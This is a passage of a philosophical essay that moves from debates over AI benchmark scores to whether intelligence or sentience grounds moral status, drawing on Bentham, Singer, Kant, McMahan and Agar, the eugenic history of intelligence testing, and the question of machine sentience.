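Defenders of AI reply that sceptics change the standard each time a machine meets it. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, reputedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous. Within two months, GPT-6 Astra had scored eight times that on the standard set-up and almost 100% on the adapted one. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether models can invent new ideas.

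The complaint is fair when a critic treated a test as decisive until a machine passed it, but unfair when the machine's success exposed a gap in the test, as Deep Blue's victory did with chess. We can tell the two apart by checking what the critic said beforehand. Mitchell's objection about tasks and jobs does not depend on the latest score, because other researchers raised it years ago, and her evidence about contamination and reworded questions shows what a better test would look like. Some of that evidence is ageing, however. The kiwi experiment used models that are at least a year old, and we can't assume that Fable 5.2 would make the same mistake.

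Enthusiasts change the standard too. They may quote results from the adapted set-up when it favours their model and from the standard one otherwise, or use an exam score to make claims about whole professions. The researcher Ethan Mollick was more careful when he called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's trial come closer to what Mitchell asks for, because both use real work and judge the finished product. People were ahead on both in November 2026. But the index rose by almost 39 points in 13 months, so a sceptic who relies on it should say now what score would be enough.

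## Intelligence as a measure of moral worth

Machines now lead people on many tests, yet hardly anyone concludes that a machine's interests count for more than a person's. Many people do draw that kind of conclusion about animals. Asked why they may kill a pig for food but not a person, they often answer that humans can reason, plan and tell right from wrong. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The better a being can reason, the higher its moral status.
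2. Humans reason better than other animals.
3. So humans have higher moral status than other animals.
4. So when a human interest conflicts with an equally strong interest of an animal, the human interest should win.

The words "equally strong" matter because intelligence can also change how much a being has at stake. A person who dies loses plans and friendships that a rabbit never had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan think death is much worse for an ordinary adult than for most animals. Someone can therefore rescue a person before a rabbit while giving both the same status.

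The argument above goes further. Suppose there is one dose of painkiller, and a pig's pain is 5 on some common scale and a person's is 3. If their interests count equally, the pig should get the dose. If the pig's interests count half as much, its pain counts as 2.5, so the person should get the dose.

### Reasoning or suffering

Jeremy Bentham attacked the first premise in a footnote to a book he published in 1789. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and wrote that the question is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" He thought intelligence mattered only through its effect on suffering. In the same footnote, he accepted killing animals for food, partly because they do not spend long periods dreading what is coming.

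In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer turned this into the principle of equal consideration, which gives similar interests the same weight whoever has them. The principle does not require equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting. Singer also does not assume that more intelligent beings always suffer more. Soldiers can tell a prisoner of war that he will go home unharmed, but nobody can explain this to a captured wild animal, so it may be as terrified as if it were about to die.

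Singer also quotes an 1809 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's greater understanding did not make him lord of others or their property. If greater intelligence does not entitle a person to extra consideration among humans, it is hard to see why it should entitle one species to more than another.

Defenders of the argument can answer by changing the first premise. Immanuel Kant based human dignity on autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. On the usual reading, everyone with this capacity is a person and has the same full moral status, however well they reason. This threshold view explains why Newton had the same moral status as his neighbours. On a scalar view, status keeps rising with ability, so cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed.

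### Humans below the threshold

The threshold view has trouble with humans who cannot reason in the required way. Most babies will later be able to, and people with advanced dementia once could, but McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers people who never can, because they were born with mental capacities no higher than those of the most developed animals. Most of us, he writes, would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Nobody would suggest killing one of these disabled people, even to save several others. If the capacity to reason determined moral status, we should judge the two cases the same way.

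At a conference, someone asked McMahan what such comparisons could achieve, given how often people with severe disabilities suffer neglect and cruelty. He replied that the philosophers who introduced the comparison took the protection of disabled people for granted and wanted to improve the treatment of animals. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, has questioned the assumption that people fitting his description exist. Her caution about judging what others can do is sensible, but the problem remains as long as some humans fall below the threshold.

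One reply bases moral status on an individual's kind. Carl Cohen, defending animal experiments in 1986, argued that humans who cannot reason morally still belong to a kind whose members normally can. This gives the answer most people want, but it is unclear why an individual should gain status from abilities that only others of its kind have. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, imagines giving a sheep the mental powers of a human. The sheep would surely deserve the protections of a person, although sheep as a kind cannot reason. Cohen's defenders could say that either an individual's own abilities or its kind is enough. That is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the capacity to reason is what gives status.

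McMahan raises a different problem for the view that belonging to the human species is enough for full moral status. Many people accept abortion or research on embryos, even though embryos are human. This objection doesn't work against someone who gives embryos full status, but it should trouble everyone else who relies on species membership.

Shelly Kagan offered a subtler version in 2016, arguing that a human born with a severe disability could have been a person if things had gone differently, whereas a dog could not. But Joel Feinberg remarked of potential more generally that a potential president has no right to command the army, and it is doubtful how much moral worth an unrealised possibility can confer.

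A more practical reply is to treat all humans as having full status because any other rule would invite abuse. Officials who could decide which humans counted would make mistakes, and the victims would include people who could reason well. This is a good reason for the rule. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rule would then protect disabled people for the sake of others, when most of us think we owe that protection to disabled people themselves.

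None of these replies successfully defends the original argument. We can be far more certain that using a disabled person as a source of organs is wrong than that moral status depends on reasoning, so we should reject the premise about reasoning. Persons may still have claims that other beings lack, such as a claim to make their own decisions, but their pain need not count for more.

### Beings more intelligent than humans

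On the scalar view, a future being that reasoned far better than any person, perhaps a genetically altered human or a machine, would outrank people as people supposedly outrank pigs. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that the threshold view avoids this result. On that view, moral status depends on whether a being can reason practically and hold others to account, not on how well it does so. A being with greater powers would therefore be an enhanced person with the same status as other persons.

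Agar replies that there may be a further threshold higher up. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between a strong threshold, beyond which no improvement affects moral status, and a weak one, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal and still be in the same class, but a student who improves enough moves up. All persons alive today might likewise be in one class, so their equality does not show whether a higher class exists.

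McMahan argues that the inviolability of persons doesn't rule out a higher status, because few people believe it is absolute. He thinks most would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent a very large number of murders. Higher status could then mean that even more lives would have to be at risk to justify the killing. For example, if saving 10,000 people could justify sacrificing one person, it might take a million to justify sacrificing a superior being.

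Buchanan's best challenge is that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for this higher moral status. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore already qualify. He suggests deferring to sincere beings of greater intelligence, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

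The comparison is weak because a student can check the proof that 0.999… = 1. If x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, and subtracting x from 10x leaves 9x = 9, so x = 1. Agar's superior beings would ask people to accept a lower status for reasons people could not check even in principle, and the beings would benefit from that judgment. Their sincerity would not be much of a safeguard, since people can sincerely believe whatever suits them.

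Still, the threshold view needs to explain why falling slightly below the line matters so much when enormous differences above it don't matter at all. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes this as a widely discussed problem for any theory that requires a "sufficient degree" of some property. Buchanan has a partial answer. If the property is the ability to give and respond to reasons, then a being with that ability, however intelligent, could explain itself to us, ask for our consent and hear our objections. Having this ability does seem importantly different from lacking it. But although a threshold set there protects people from superior beings, it excludes babies and some disabled people.

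McMahan shows how hard it is to place chimpanzees below us while giving equal status to all humans and to beings with far greater minds. He imagines "supra-persons" whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If they have the same status as we do, and we have the same status as the most severely disabled humans, then supra-persons and those humans have equal status despite a mental gap more than twice as large as the one between us and chimpanzees. The smaller gap can then hardly justify placing chimpanzees below us.

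Bernard Williams thought people could side with humanity without proving that it ranks highest. He wrote that if wise aliens proposed to remove us for the good of the universe, the proper question would be which side we are on. Loyalty to our own species may be a good reason to resist, but the aliens could give the same reason for siding with one another, so it doesn't establish whose interests count for more.

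Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings of higher moral status, because their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody owes them existence. Douglas argued in 2013 that such beings might leave ordinary humans with less protection from harm without making the distribution of protection worse across all beings. Even if he is right, humans would still have reason to worry about losing protection.

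Equal consideration does not remove the worry entirely. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from everything than people do that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. The monster would get everything because its interests are very strong, not because they have special status, and this would be true even if it were quite stupid.

### How intelligence became a claim to rule

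*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the link between intellect and rank to ancient Greece. Plato made the radical proposal that philosophers should rule. His pupil Aristotle used differences in reason to defend the existing order, in which masters ruled slaves, men ruled women and humans ruled animals. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers relied more on divine or inherited right. From the seventeenth century, republicans wanted a substitute for hereditary rule, and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. Singer admires Jefferson's remark about Newton, but Jefferson also hoped for a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent, and he enslaved hundreds of people.

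Europeans used their technology to conquer other peoples, and took it as proof of a superior intellect that entitled them to do so. In the nineteenth century, some scientists measured skulls for data to support this ranking of peoples. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, thought the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and wanted to discourage them from having children.

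Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test in France to find children who needed special education, not to rank everyone. American psychologists in the eugenics movement adapted it for ranking. During the First World War, they tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank "Nordic" people highest in intelligence and Black Americans lowest. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring in stricter immigration laws.

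In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded" partly on the basis of an intelligence test. They had also judged her baby daughter to be below average, though the girl later made her school's honour roll.

The podcast The Good Robot advertises an interview with Cave by saying that "card-carrying eugenicists" created the concept of intelligence. That description fits Galton and the American testers better than Binet. Cave is more careful in his own paper, where he takes no position on the science of general intelligence and grants that the misuse of a concept does not discredit the whole field of mental testing.

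Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) attacked two ideas: that intelligence is a single thing one number can capture, and that this number ranks people by worth. The second idea does not follow from the first, as *The New Atlantis* also points out. It warns that people who connect the two may one day rank machines above humans.

One of Gould's examples shows why questions of measurement and moral worth should stay separate. He accused Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century collector of skulls, of unconsciously distorting his measurements to favour white people. In 2011 Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured nearly half of the skulls and found Morton's figures mostly accurate. This finding would have weakened the case against Morton's racial ranking if that case had depended on errors in his measurements, but even accurate skull volumes cannot show that one person's interests count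 for more than another's.

The people who decided that intelligence conferred a right to rule were usually those who expected to rank highest, and they repeatedly reached conclusions that suited them. This history gives us some reason to distrust similar verdicts now, including human verdicts about animals and any that Agar's superior beings might give about humans. But it does not prove those verdicts false, so we still need arguments such as Bentham's and McMahan's.

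Cave also suggests that people who associate intelligence with mastery will naturally fear that intelligent machines will enslave them. This may explain why the fear is so common, particularly among those the old ranking favoured, but it does not show whether such machines could take control.

People still use the word "intelligent" as praise. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes behaviour and evaluates it. For example, OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence refers to "economically valuable work", which implies a judgement about which work matters. But a concept can be evaluative without being about moral status. Health is also a thick concept, and hardly anyone thinks that healthy people's interests count for more than sick people's.

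### Whether sentience can be measured

The main rival criterion is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It covers babies, severely disabled people and many animals, and it explains why kicking a dog wrongs the dog. But sentience is much harder to test for than the ability to solve a puzzle.

Sentience may not be a single quantity either. In 2020 Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed five dimensions of animal consciousness: how rich perception is, how rich good and bad feelings are, how unified experience is at one time, how it connects over time, and self-awareness. An octopus, with most of its nerve cells in its arms, might have rich perception but less unified experience than a crow. To say which is more conscious, we would have to decide how much weight to give each dimension, just as we would to say which is more intelligent.

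If the question is whose suffering matters, the capacity for good and bad feelings should get more weight than sharp eyesight. But equal consideration also requires comparing the strength of feelings across species, and there is no agreed unit for that. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that the range between a chicken's best and worst feelings is about a third of a human's, with plausible values from almost zero to nearly nine tenths. The estimate relied partly on evidence about cognitive abilities, so it still used intelligence as a proxy for feeling.

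It is unsettled whether machines can have experiences at all. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the right computations would be enough or whether experience also requires something biological. Public opinion cannot resolve this dispute. The paper cites a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which about a third of participants denied that a language model could have any experience, while people who used such models more attributed more experience to them.

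Meertens and colleagues propose evaluating machines for "awareness" instead, with a profile of separate abilities. They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. This definition makes awareness easier to test, and useful to someone who wants to know whether a delivery robot will notice a pedestrian. But the definition is very close to the working definition of intelligence, and a high score would not show that the robot could suffer.

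The difficulty of measuring how much a being can feel is a poor reason to go back to intelligence, which is easier to test but measures something else. People can also act sensibly without a precise scale. A farmer who doubts that hens feel as much as humans can still give them more space, because it costs little and the hens may be suffering greatly.

In animals, intelligence may be some evidence of sentience, because humans have both and share much of their nervous system with other mammals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this connection may not hold for AI. A system with an unfamiliar pattern of abilities could be highly intelligent without feeling anything, so its intelligence would not be evidence that it can suffer. Its reports of pain would also be hard to interpret, because a language model has learned from many human descriptions of pain and could produce a convincing one whether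 or not it felt any.

Kant's and Bentham's criteria usually agree about healthy human adults, but some machines would force us to choose between them. A machine that could set its own ends, give reasons and keep its promises, but had no experiences, would apparently be a person on Kant's view. On Bentham's view, nobody could wrong it by switching it off, because nothing could be good or bad for it. A much simpler machine that could feel pain would have a claim on us under Bentham's view but not under Kant's.
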